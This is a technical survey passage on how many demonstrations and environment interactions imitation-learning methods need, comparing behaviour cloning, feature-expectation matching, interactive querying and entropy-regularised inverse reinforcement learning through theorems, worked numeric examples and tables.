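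The theorem requires 4096|S|³|A|H⁵R_max³/α³ teacher runs, times a logarithmic factor. A factor of |S||A| comes from waiting for state-action pairs that the teacher rarely visits, and |S|² comes from estimating the probabilities of |S| next states for each pair. With ten states, four actions, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and an error of 10% of the largest return, this is about 4 × 10¹⁵ runs. The bound on the learner's own runs is even larger. These bounds are not tight and are meant to show only that both numbers of runs grow polynomially. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for visit frequencies, n visits to a pair give an expected total variation error of at most ½√(|S|/n), so the visits per pair need to grow only linearly with |S|.

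Abbeel and Ng also study continuous systems, such as a helicopter, whose next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus noise. For these systems, the numbers of demonstrations and of the learner's own trials needed are polynomial in the dimensions of the state and the controls.

The stopping rule compares two returns, so the learner needs access to the reward. A learner with access only to the features could still compare its average feature sums with the expert's, and later methods do something similar.

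### Learning the model from demonstrations alone

Syed and Schapire sketched a way to run the multiplicative-weights algorithm without knowing the transition probabilities or interacting with the environment. The learner estimates the probabilities from recordings of the expert, which now have to include actions. It uses these estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited at least on the order of |S|²/(4ε²) times, up to a logarithmic factor. In the learner's model, all other pairs lead to a "dead state".

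This model gives pessimistic estimates for unfamiliar state-action pairs. If the dead state has the lowest possible value of every feature, no policy can perform much better in the model than in reality. The expert's policy performs about as well in both, because it rarely leaves the familiar pairs. A policy that matches the expert in the model therefore comes close to the expert in reality. But the learner cannot find a better route that the expert never took, which limits the algorithm's ability to outperform a bad expert.

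Up to a constant factor, the number of trajectories is

|S|³|A|/(8ε³) · ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ)

For the grid world with 16,384 cells and four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ trajectories, whereas the same algorithm needs 14,126 for 64 features when the transition probabilities are known. The formula contains no discount factor. Syed and Schapire say that the estimated model adds O(ε) to the value gap, so the effect of a long horizon must be in the constant that O(ε) omits.

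### Querying a simulator

When the learner has a simulator, the demonstrations no longer have to show how the environment works. Kamoutsi and colleagues assume a simulator that accepts any state and action. By contrast, their companion paper, *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, uses updates that contain the transition matrix, so the learner has to know it.

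The 2021 method searches over visit frequencies instead of policies. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted fraction of time that the learner spends taking action a in state s. The learner's expected cost is linear in μ, which makes the search easier, but not every choice of μ corresponds to a policy. A car cannot be in a state more often than it starts there or arrives there. For each state, this gives an imbalance that must be zero:

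b(s) = D(s) − [Σₐ μ(s, a) − γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)]/(1−γ)

where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Kamoutsi and colleagues turn the search into a game with the objective

w·(ρ(μ) − ρ_E) + Σₛ u(s) b(s)

Here ρ(μ) lists the learner's expected cost for each cost feature, and ρ_E lists the expert's. One player chooses μ to make the objective small. The other chooses cost weights w, which emphasise costs where the learner does worse than the expert, and numbers u(s), which penalise any imbalance. Each iteration uses three calls to the simulator to get a noisy estimate of how both players should adjust, and the learner never has to solve a complete planning problem.

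A table with an entry for every state would be too large, so the method restricts μ to mixtures of n_μ given distributions and u to combinations of given functions. The theorem requires

m = 8 ln(4n_c/δ)/ε²

trajectories, where n_c is the number of cost features and ε is already the normalised error. For 64 cost features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 6,833 trajectories. The number of iterations is a separate requirement, of order

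β² n_μ ln(1/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²)

or β√(n_μ³ ln(1/δ))/((1−γ)ε) if that is larger. The parameter β, which is at least 2, limits the size of u. With n_μ = 64, β = 2 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 770 million iterations before constants. Neither budget depends on the number of states.

The constant 8 in m comes from allotting half of ε to the sampling error. The other half covers the truncation error, because each recording is ln(2/ε)/(1−γ) steps long, or 300 steps here. The printed constants therefore leave no allowance for error from the unfinished search, so it is safer to read the guarantee as a small multiple of ε.

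There is also an approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. It can reach 2/(1−γ) times the sum of the error in representing a value function and β times the error in representing the target frequencies. With γ = 0.99 and β = 2, an error of 0.001 in the frequencies can add 0.4 to the normalised cost, more than the permitted ε. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest building the distributions from the runs of simple hand-made policies or of cheaper, less skilled experts. The learner then looks for the best mixture of those policies.

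### Exploring the real environment without rewards

No one can place a car in an arbitrary state on a real road, so the learner has to begin each episode at the start and drive to the states it needs to learn about. *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, by Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2022), covers a learner that interacts with the real environment like this and receives no rewards. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report that this learner's regret, the sum of the value gaps over K episodes, grows at most as √K. The average gap then falls at least as fast as 1/√K, so an average gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. More episodes do not correct errors in the learner's estimate of the expert's behavior, so the number of demonstrations has to be chosen separately.

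Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) studied environments whose transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their recordings show only states, as in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 setting. According to Li and colleagues, these numbers are sufficient and necessary, up to constants and logarithms:

| Budget | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data | W²/((1−γ)²ε²) | W²/((1−γ)²ε²) |
| Interaction with the environment | d³/((1−γ)^4.5 ε²) | d/((1−γ)²ε²) |

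W limits the size of the reward weights. The requirement for expert data is settled, but the two bounds on interaction differ by a factor of d²/(1−γ)^2.5. For d = 64 and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 400 million.

The method of Li and colleagues themselves learns a reward and a model of the environment at the same time. It chooses the reward from a class R and the model from a class P. Each round has five steps:

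1. Run the latest policy for one episode in the real environment and add the episode to the data.
2. Choose a reward under which the expert's average return over the demonstrations exceeds the learner's. An online-learning rule takes all earlier episodes into account, so that the choice does not swing back and forth.
3. Keep every model in P that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one.
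4. Among these models and all policies, find the pair with the highest predicted return.
5. Use that policy in the next round.

After K rounds, the learner returns an equal mixture of the K policies.

Step 4 is optimistic, whereas Syed and Schapire's dead state is pessimistic. Optimism makes sense only for a learner that can test its predictions. If the optimistic model is right, the policy does well, and if it is wrong, the next episode provides data that help correct it.

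The guarantee assumes that total returns lie between 0 and 1, so ε is again the normalised error. Up to logarithms, the two budgets are

m: σ_E² ln(N_R/δ)/ε² + ln(N_R/δ)/ε

K: [1 + σ²(d_E ln(N_P/δ) + ln(N_R/δ))]/ε² + [d_E ln(N_P/δ) + ln(N_R/δ)]/ε

Here N_R and N_P are the numbers of rewards and models needed to approximate the two classes. Roughly, d_E is the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each one can contradict a model that fits all the earlier ones. The term σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in R, and σ² is the largest variance of the return for any policy the learner might choose.

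The run length H appears only in logarithms, partly because Li and colleagues assume that the reward and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If they could differ from step to step, ln N_R and ln N_P would grow with H.

For a reward that is linear in k features, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, the bound on the number of demonstrations can use ln(2k/δ) in place of ln(N_R/δ), because Syed and Schapire's maximum-norm argument from 2007 still applies. This avoids the factor of order k that they removed, which ln N_R would bring back.

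If the expert's return has a standard deviation of 0.1, its variance is 0.01, and the main term in the number of demonstrations is 25 times smaller than at the largest possible variance of 0.25. If the environment and the expert are deterministic and the start state is fixed, every demonstration is identical and one is enough, although the formula still gives ln(N_R/δ)/ε.

### How the methods compare

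Li and colleagues compare their bounds with those of earlier methods, after rescaling all the bounds to total returns of at most 1. The table gives the main terms for their method and for those of Liu and colleagues (2021), Xu and colleagues (2023 and 2024) and Viano and colleagues (2024). For every method, interaction means episodes in the real environment without rewards.

| Method | What it assumes | Demonstrations | Episodes |
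|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Finitely many states, deterministic expert | √H \|S\|/ε | H \|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Environment is a weighted combination of d known models | H d²/ε² | H² d³/ε² |
| Viano and colleagues, 2024 | Transition probabilities linear in d features | d/ε² | H² d³/ε² |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | General classes of rewards and value functions | ln N_R/ε² | H² d_E ln(N_R N_Q)/ε² |
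| Li and colleagues | General classes of rewards and models | σ_E² ln N_R/ε² | σ² d_E ln N_P/ε² |

N_Q counts value functions as N_R counts rewards, and each paper defines d_E differently. In their text, Li and colleagues give the 2023 method's interaction bound with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The 1/ε² version is probably right, since only it matches the table's entry after rescaling.

No method in the table needs the fewest demonstrations in every case. The 2023 method has the same rate as replay estimation, although it must learn the transition probabilities by exploring. With ten states, four actions, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, it needs about 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each state-action pair has its own reward, ln N_R is about 40, and the method of Li and colleagues needs up to 100,000. Their method needs fewer than 10,000 only if the standard deviation of the expert's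 return is below about 0.16. Unlike replay estimation, it still compares the learner with the plain average over the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version on simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations per task and averaging its scores over three training runs. It reached 96% of the expert's score with a one-legged hopper and 90% with a two-legged walker, while the 2024 method of Xu and colleagues reached 95% and 91%. With a humanoid, it reached 99%, compared with 34% for Xu and colleagues' method and 6% for behaviour cloning.

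### How much interaction is necessary?

Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds for both budgets. In their example, the first action affects whether the agent reaches a state that earns rewards or one that earns none, and it then stays there. Any learner that comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1/2 needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations. It also needs on the order of

σ² ln²|P| · e^(−m)/ε²

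episodes, where |P| is the number of possible models. They conclude that their method uses the smallest possible amount of interaction, up to logarithms, when demonstrations are scarce.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the factor e^(−m) is close to 1 only when there are almost no demonstrations, and the same theorem shows that no learner can succeed with so few. For ε = 0.005 and σ² = 0.01, σ²/ε² is 400, and with m = 400 the factor is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Another term in the theorem shrinks more slowly, but before constants it gives fewer than 300 episodes here. Without the factor e^(−m), the bound could be over 400,000. The theorem therefore gives little information about how much a learner must interact once it has enough demonstrations. The lower bound of Moulin and colleagues for linear environments has no such factor, perhaps because recordings without actions cannot show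 the learner how to act.

### When asking the expert helps

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) count how many questions the learner asks the expert. The learner runs its own policy in the real environment, without seeing rewards, and can ask what the expert would do in the states it reaches. If the expert is a human driver, they have to say what to do in the middle of the learner's mistakes. Answers are much easier to get when the expert is a program, such as a large language model that a smaller one learns to imitate.

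The benefit depends on which rewards, value functions or policies the learner can represent. A learner searches a limited class of these, such as all those that a small neural network can compute. The expert's value function Q_E(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. For each item in the left column, the table shows whether a learner whose class contains that item can succeed with an amount of data that grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, and polynomially with H and 1/ε.

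| What the class contains | Demonstrations only | With questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

If the class contains the expert's policy, behaviour cloning is enough, and Foster and colleagues (2024) give bounds for this case.

Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with only demonstrations can need on the order of X/ε of them, where X is proportional to the number of states. In their example, runs last only two steps, the expert is optimal, and there are only two candidates for the expert's value function. With X = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. Their interactive method would need only one question, asked in a state that the expert never visits.

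The reason is that the value gap depends on the states the learner visits:

V(expert) − V(π) = Σₕ E_π[Q_E(sₕ, expert's action) − Q_E(sₕ, learner's action)]

The expectation is over runs of the learner's policy π, but the demonstrations cover only states the expert visits. The interactive method, OVI, therefore learns the policy one step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to step h and queries the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It then repeatedly searches for a value function that maximizes the gap in value between the expert's actions and its own, and shifts its policy at step h towards actions with a high value. Earlier steps no longer change, so the distribution of states at step h stays fixed during this search.

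A variant of OVI needs on the order of H³Q_max² ln(|Q|/δ)/ε² questions, where H is the number of steps in a run, Q_max is the largest possible return and |Q| is the number of candidate value functions. With H = 2, two candidates, Q_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 questions. Raising H to 100 increases the number to about 370 million, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short tasks. The number of runs the variant itself makes in the environment still grows as 1/ε⁴.

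Viano and colleagues give another two-step example, in which a learner that knows the reward exactly and can question the expert still needs on the order of X/ε rounds of interaction. The reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead there, so the learner has to try actions in the environment or ask the expert. The 2004 theorem avoids this requirement by assuming that the learner already knows the transition probabilities. In the bounds of Li and colleagues, the ln N_P in the number of episodes comes from having to learn them.

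Experiments on four standard control tasks support the distinction between policies and value functions. The expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had layers of 2 to 64 units. The learners received either ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions, and Viano and colleagues averaged the results over 50 repetitions. With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well. DAgger is an older method in which the expert supplies actions for the states in the learner's runs, and the learner is trained to copy them. Both methods got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI performed well even with two units per layer. These experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover.

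## Faster rates and what they measure, 2024 to 2026

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the error of behaviour cloning, measured as a squared distance between the expert's runs and the learner's, falls as 1/m when the learner can represent the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the same rate in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for a learner that matches feature expectations. The older bounds, which fall only as 1/√m, limit a different quantity, the value gap, so they are consistent with both results.

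### Cloning the distribution of runs

Foster and colleagues study a cloner that picks, from a class Π of policies, the one that makes the recorded actions most likely. The probability of a whole run is the product of its start-state, transition and action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so the chosen policy also makes the recorded runs most likely, and the cloner can find it without knowing the transitions.

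The squared Hellinger distance compares the probabilities P(τ) and Q(τ) that two policies give to each run τ:

D²(P, Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

It is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 2 if they have no run in common. If Π contains the expert's policy and has |Π| members, then with probability at least 1−δ

D²(expert, learner) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/m

The same distance can represent a larger or smaller error, depending on the expert. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at the start of each run. If the driver always takes road A and the learner takes road B in a small fraction x of its runs, D² is about x. If the driver tosses a fair coin and the learner takes road A with probability 0.5 + x, D² is about x². A squared distance of 0.0001 therefore corresponds to a mistake in 0.01% of runs when the driver always takes road A, but to a shift of one percentage point in the probability of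 taking road A when the driver tosses a coin.

### Experts who always do the same thing

For a deterministic expert, the value gap falls as fast as the squared distance. A counting argument shows this when every policy in the class is deterministic too:

1. The cloner picks a policy that agrees with every recorded action.
2. If a policy departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction ρ of the expert's runs, it agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1−ρ)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ρm).
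3. By the union bound, with probability at least 1−δ, no policy with ρ above ln(|Π|/δ)/m agrees with all of them.
4. A run without any departure earns the learner what it would have earned the expert, and a run with one costs at most V_max, the largest possible return.

The value gap is then at most

V_max ln(|Π|/δ)/m

Foster and colleagues prove the same rate, with a constant of 8, for classes that also contain stochastic policies. Older analyses averaged the cloner's mistakes over steps, then multiplied by H to account for the damage each mistake could do. This counts a run H times if it has mistakes at every step, although the run can lose its return only once.

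The new bound depends explicitly on H only through V_max, but the size of the policy class can also depend on H. Suppose there are ten states and four actions, with H = 100, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. If the expert uses the same rule at every step, there are 4¹⁰ candidate policies, and 10,000 demonstrations limit the gap to 0.17 out of 100. If the rule may differ from step to step, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and the limit is 13.9. The quadratic worst-case rate for cloning comes from the second case. Neural networks normally use the same parameters at every step, so the first case is more relevant to practice.

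No learner can improve on a rate of order H/m for every policy class. Foster and colleagues prove this using an example with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Their lower bound holds even if the learner knows the transitions and can ask the expert what to do during its own runs. Asking the expert does help with some classes. In one two-step example, the expert's first choice follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second choice repairs any mistake. DAgger needs to learn only the rule for the second choice, whereas a cloner has to learn the complicated one.

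Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about H by cloning neural-network experts in tasks of varying length, with rewards scaled to keep the expert's average return the same. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap between clone and expert in a simulated walker or the Atari game Beamrider. The gap grew with length in a task of closing open brackets in the right order. The expert's network also became more complex in that task, by a measure based on the size of its weights, so the class needed to represent it grew.

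### Experts who vary

A driver who tosses a coin is harder to imitate. For random experts, Foster and colleagues bound the value gap by a term of order

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/m)

plus a term that falls as 1/m, up to a logarithm. Here σ² measures how much the expert's own choices change its return:

σ² = Σₜ E[(V_E(sₜ) − Q_E(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Q_E is the expert's value function, as before, and V_E(s) is its average over the actions the expert may choose in state s. If the driver always reacts to traffic in the same way, σ² is zero, however much the traffic changes the return. The corresponding bound of Li and colleagues uses the full variance of the return, which is never smaller than σ² because it also includes the randomness of the environment.

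Suppose road A gives a return of 1 and road B gives 0. The coin-tossing driver then has σ² = 0.25. After m demonstrations, the recorded frequency of road A typically differs from 0.5 by 0.5/√m, and the cloner copies that frequency. The table shows the result when the driver took road A in less than half of the demonstrations. Its last column gives the gap for a driver who always takes road A, at the same squared distance.

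| Demonstrations | Error in frequency | Squared distance D² | Gap, coin-tossing driver | Gap, deterministic driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 |

Collecting 100 times as many demonstrations reduces the squared distance by a factor of 100, but it reduces the coin-tossing driver's value gap only by a factor of 10, as in the bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality. This is because a squared distance of order 1/m is a distance of order 1/√m, and the value gap shrinks at the same rate as the distance when the expert's returns depend on random choices.

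Foster and colleagues prove that this slow rate is unavoidable: for any learner, there is a problem with three states and two actions where the gap is at least of order √(σ²/m) with probability at least 1/8. The 1/m rate that Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 for random experts in finite processes applies to the expected gap. The driver's coin favours road A as often as road B, so a learner that copies its frequency sometimes does better than the driver and sometimes worse. These differences cancel on average, but not for a team with one set of recordings.

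The variance also determines how the number of demonstrations grows with H. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ² can be of order H², and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap then grows as H². But if no single action changes the expected return by more than 1, σ² is at most H. With H = 100, σ² is then at most 100 instead of up to 10,000.

### When the class does not contain the expert

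These guarantees assume that some policy in the class acts exactly like the expert. Suppose instead that the best policy chooses a different action at a fraction ε_apx of the expert's steps. A cloner that minimises the number of wrong actions then has a value gap of order

V_max H (ln(|Π|/δ)/m + ε_apx)

and Foster and colleagues note that the dependence on H is tight in general. With H = 100 and ε_apx = 0.001, the second term is 10% of the largest return, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The factor H disappears if one measures the misfit by a stricter divergence between the distributions of whole runs.

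*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With next-token prediction, the learner's error can in the worst case be at least order H times that of the best model in the class, and Rohatgi and colleagues see little hope that any efficient algorithm could do substantially better. They leave open whether querying the expert would help, and they doubt that one of their measures of misfit is meaningful for language-model training.

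Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive a related bound for maximum likelihood that suggests where a factor of H can come from. The bound multiplies the best policy's squared distance from the expert by 4(2 + ln B), where B is the largest ratio of the expert's probability of a run to the best policy's probability of the same run. If this ratio can reach 2 at each step, B is 2ᴴ and ln B is about 0.69H.

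### Matching with an entropy bonus

The 2004 algorithm plans for a guessed reward, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the planner from one deterministic policy to a very different one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a smoother version, in which the learner also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. The entropy of a choice with probabilities pᵢ is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 for a certain choice and ln 2 for a fair coin. For weights w, the planner maximises

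w·μ(π) + β × (expected sum of entropies over the run)

where β > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Runs have a fixed length H, rewards are undiscounted, and features may depend on actions and on the step. The best policy π_w chooses action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where Q and V include future bonuses. It resembles the softmax expert of Brown and Niekum, with 1/β in place of their confidence parameter c.

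Let J(w) be the highest value of this objective. With exact knowledge of the expert's feature expectations, the learner would minimise

L(w) = J(w) − w·μ_E

In practice it has only the average over the demonstrations, and minimises

L̂(w) = J(w) − w·μ̂_E = L(w) − w·(μ̂_E − μ_E)

The slope of J at w is μ(π_w). Wherever the slope of L̂ is zero, the learner's feature expectations therefore equal the estimate, so this is still a matching method. The loss also measures the quality of imitation. Up to a constant, L(w) is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's runs to those of π_w,

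KL(P, Q) = Σ_τ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ))

which is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance.

### How curvature produces the 1/m rate

The sampling error appears in L̂ only as a linear term, which tilts the loss without changing its curvature. Without the entropy bonus, J is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each deterministic policy, so its graph consists of flat faces that meet at edges. The bonus rounds it into a bowl. Tilting a one-dimensional bowl of curvature c by a slope e moves its lowest point by about e/c, and at that new point the original bowl is only about e²/(2c) above its minimum. Here e is the error of an average, which is of order 1/√m, so the excess loss is of order 1/m.

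For the coin-tossing driver, let β = 1 and let the only feature be 1 for road A and 0 for road B. The driver's behaviour is optimal for w = 0, where the curvature is 0.25. If the driver takes road A with frequency 0.505 in 10,000 demonstrations, the tilt is 0.005 and the estimated weight is 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. The KL divergence is 0.005²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.00005.

With several features, the curvature is a matrix M, the matrix of second derivatives of J, and the bowl may be steep in one direction and shallow in another. Let w∗ be the minimiser of L and ŵ that of L̂, both within a limit on the length of the weights, and write u = ŵ − w∗ and e = μ̂_E − μ_E. The proof measures u by ‖u‖_M, where ‖u‖_M² = u·Mu, and e by ‖e‖_M⁻¹, where M is replaced by its inverse. Theorem 4.4 then follows in six steps:

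1. Since w∗ and ŵ are minimisers, the true slope changes between them by only a limited amount: u·(∇L(ŵ) − ∇L(w∗)) ≤ u·e.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u·e ≤ ‖u‖_M ‖e‖_M⁻¹.
3. Close enough to w∗, the curvature changes by at most a factor of 2.72. The left side of step 1 is therefore at least 0.63 ‖u‖_M².
4. Dividing by ‖u‖_M gives ‖u‖_M ≤ 1.58 ‖e‖_M⁻¹.
5. The excess loss L(ŵ) − L(w∗) is at most u·e, because ŵ minimises the tilted loss. It is therefore at most 1.58 ‖e‖_M⁻¹ squared, and dividing by β turns it into excess KL divergence.
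6. A version of Bernstein's inequality for vectors bounds ‖e‖_M⁻¹.

Up to constants, the squared parameter error ‖ŵ − w∗‖_M² is with probability at least 1−δ at most

d∗ ln(1/δ)/m + B² ln²(1/δ)/(λ∗m²)

and the excess KL divergence is at most this divided by β. B is the largest possible length of a run's vector of feature sums, λ∗ is the curvature in the shallowest direction at w∗, and d∗ is the effective dimension.

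The theorem has four main conditions:

- The rewards the learner considers are linear in k known, bounded features. The expert need not be optimal for any of them, because the theorem compares the learner with the best policy π_w.
- λ∗ is positive. The loss is flat in directions where changing the weights leaves the policy unchanged, but the learner can remove these directions and apply the theorem to the rest.
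- The learner can calculate J(w), which requires the transition probabilities, and finds the exact minimum.
- The number of demonstrations is at least of the order of B_A ln(1/δ)/(βλ∗) times the larger of B_A d∗/β and B. B_A limits how far the actions in a run can move its feature sums from what the policy would lead one to expect. It can be set to 2B if transitions are deterministic, and to 2HB otherwise.

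The last condition ensures that ŵ is close enough to w∗ for step 3. With the constants in the proof, it requires 1,182 demonstrations for the coin-tossing driver at δ = 0.05. With 10,000 demonstrations, the theorem limits the KL divergence to about 0.0014, roughly seven times the divergence's 95th percentile.

The condition requires many more demonstrations when the expert's choices rarely vary. If w = 1 and β = 0.1, the driver takes road B about once in 22,000 runs. The loss is then nearly flat, with a curvature of 0.00045, and the condition requires 6.5 million demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version without a minimum number of demonstrations, but its bound on the KL divergence can be larger by a factor of 1 + 2B_A B_w/β, where B_w limits the length of the weights. In this example, with B_w = 1, the factor is 41.

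### The effective dimension

The effective dimension compares how much the expert's feature sums vary between runs with how strongly the loss is curved:

d∗ = tr(Σ M⁻¹)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature sums, M is taken at w∗, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Variation in these feature sums does the most harm in shallow directions, where a small tilt moves the minimum a long way. In every case d∗ is at most B²/λ∗.

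If the expert is one of the policies π_w and the environment is deterministic, including the start state, then d∗ = βk. Dividing by β gives k ln(1/δ)/m as the leading term of the bound on the KL divergence. For the driver, Σ and M are both 0.25, so d∗ is 1.

A random environment increases d∗. Suppose it rains on half of all runs, and rain adds 3 to the driver's feature whichever road the driver takes. The rain adds 2.25 to the feature's variance, raising it from 0.25 to 2.5, but the curvature stays at 0.25 because it depends only on what actions can change. So d∗ rises from 1 to 10. If 50.5% of 10,000 recorded runs are rainy, the average feature is 0.015 too high. The learner can't change the weather, so it matches the average by taking road A in 51.5% of runs. Replay estimation addresses this weakness.

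A learner can avoid this by choosing the weights w that make the recorded actions most likely under π_w. This method ignores how often it rained. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it has the same minimiser as matching when the transitions and start state are deterministic. If the expert is one of the policies π_w, the method's effective dimension, measured on its own loss, is k even in a random environment.

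However, the likelihood method may be computationally hard. The matching loss is always convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill finds its minimum. The likelihood loss stays convex if only the start state is random, as in the example with rain, but random transitions can make it non-convex. In a two-step example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find two rewards with losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the reward halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally efficient when transitions are random.

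They also prove a lower bound for the parameter error. Even if the learner knows that the true weights lie in some arbitrarily small region, for all large enough m, any estimation method has a squared error of at least cβk/m with probability at least 1/2 for some weights in that region. The proof places at least 8ᵏ candidate weights so close together that no method can reliably tell them apart from m demonstrations. The constant c is about 0.00014, so the bound settles the rate but gives little information about exact numbers. The lower bound matches the upper bound, up to constants and the factor ln(1/δ), when the environment is deterministic and the expert is one of the policies π_w. In a random environment, the upper bound contains d∗, which may be much larger than βk.

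### Value gaps under a reward in the class

A small KL divergence means a small squared Hellinger distance, and the bound of Foster and colleagues converts that into a value gap for any reward with bounded returns. If the reward is linear in the learner's features, matching gives a direct guarantee instead. Let w_test be its weights. When the minimum of L̂ lies inside the limit on the weights, the learner matches μ̂_E exactly, and its value gap is

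w_test·(μ_E − μ̂_E)

This is the reward-weighted error of the plain average, and it is of order 1/√m. The entropy bonus makes the weights easier to estimate but does not make the average more accurate.

Theorem G.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also covers the case where the weights reach their limit. With probability at least 1−δ, the value gap is at most

βΔ + 2B_w ( √(2 tr(Σ) ln(2/δ)/m) + 4B ln(2/δ)/m )

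where Δ is the largest difference in total entropy between two policies. With four actions and H = 100, Δ can be 139. To keep the first term below 1% of a largest return of 100, β would have to be at most 0.0072. They suggest letting β shrink as 1/√m or setting it to zero, but a small β makes the sample-size condition of Theorem 4.4 harder to meet.

For the grid world with 64 features, normalised feature sums have length at most 1 and total variance at most 1. With B_w = 1, β = 0 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 3,517 demonstrations for a normalised error of 0.1. This is close to the 2,983 and 4,755 from the earlier vector arguments.

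### When cloning needs fewer demonstrations than matching

The grid world's expert is deterministic, so cloning has the faster rate there, but it has much more to learn than matching does. There are 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and the natural logarithm of that number is 22,713. The table compares the number of demonstrations that suffice for each method at δ = 0.05, using the counting argument for cloning and Theorem G.1 with β = 0 for matching.

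| Normalised value gap | Cloning | Matching, 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 227,161 | 3,517 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 301,000 |
| 0.001 | 23 million | 30 million |

Matching needs far fewer demonstrations than cloning until the permitted gap ε shrinks to about 0.0013. Below that, cloning needs fewer, because its requirement grows as 1/ε while that of matching grows as 1/ε². These are upper bounds, and cloning would need far fewer demonstrations if it could describe the expert's policy with a few parameters. Matching also requires known transition probabilities and a reward that is linear in the 64 features.

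Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare cloning and matching in general terms. If the expert's action probabilities follow a softmax rule with d features, cloning achieves a squared Hellinger distance of order d/m. If a reward with k features explains the expert and the environment is deterministic, matching achieves order k/m. Matching is therefore preferable when the reward is simple and the policy complicated. In a maze, for example, a single feature for reaching the exit may explain every turn, while a cloner has to learn each turn separately. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple but no reward in the class explains it.

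Continuous actions can favour matching even more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result of Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, who showed that the error of cloners with smooth policies grows exponentially with the length of the run in the worst case. A matcher avoids this growth if the true reward is linear in the learner's features and the average over the demonstrations is accurate, because Theorem G.1 does not require the learner to reproduce the distribution of whole runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments, so it is not yet clear how much the difference matters on a real robot.
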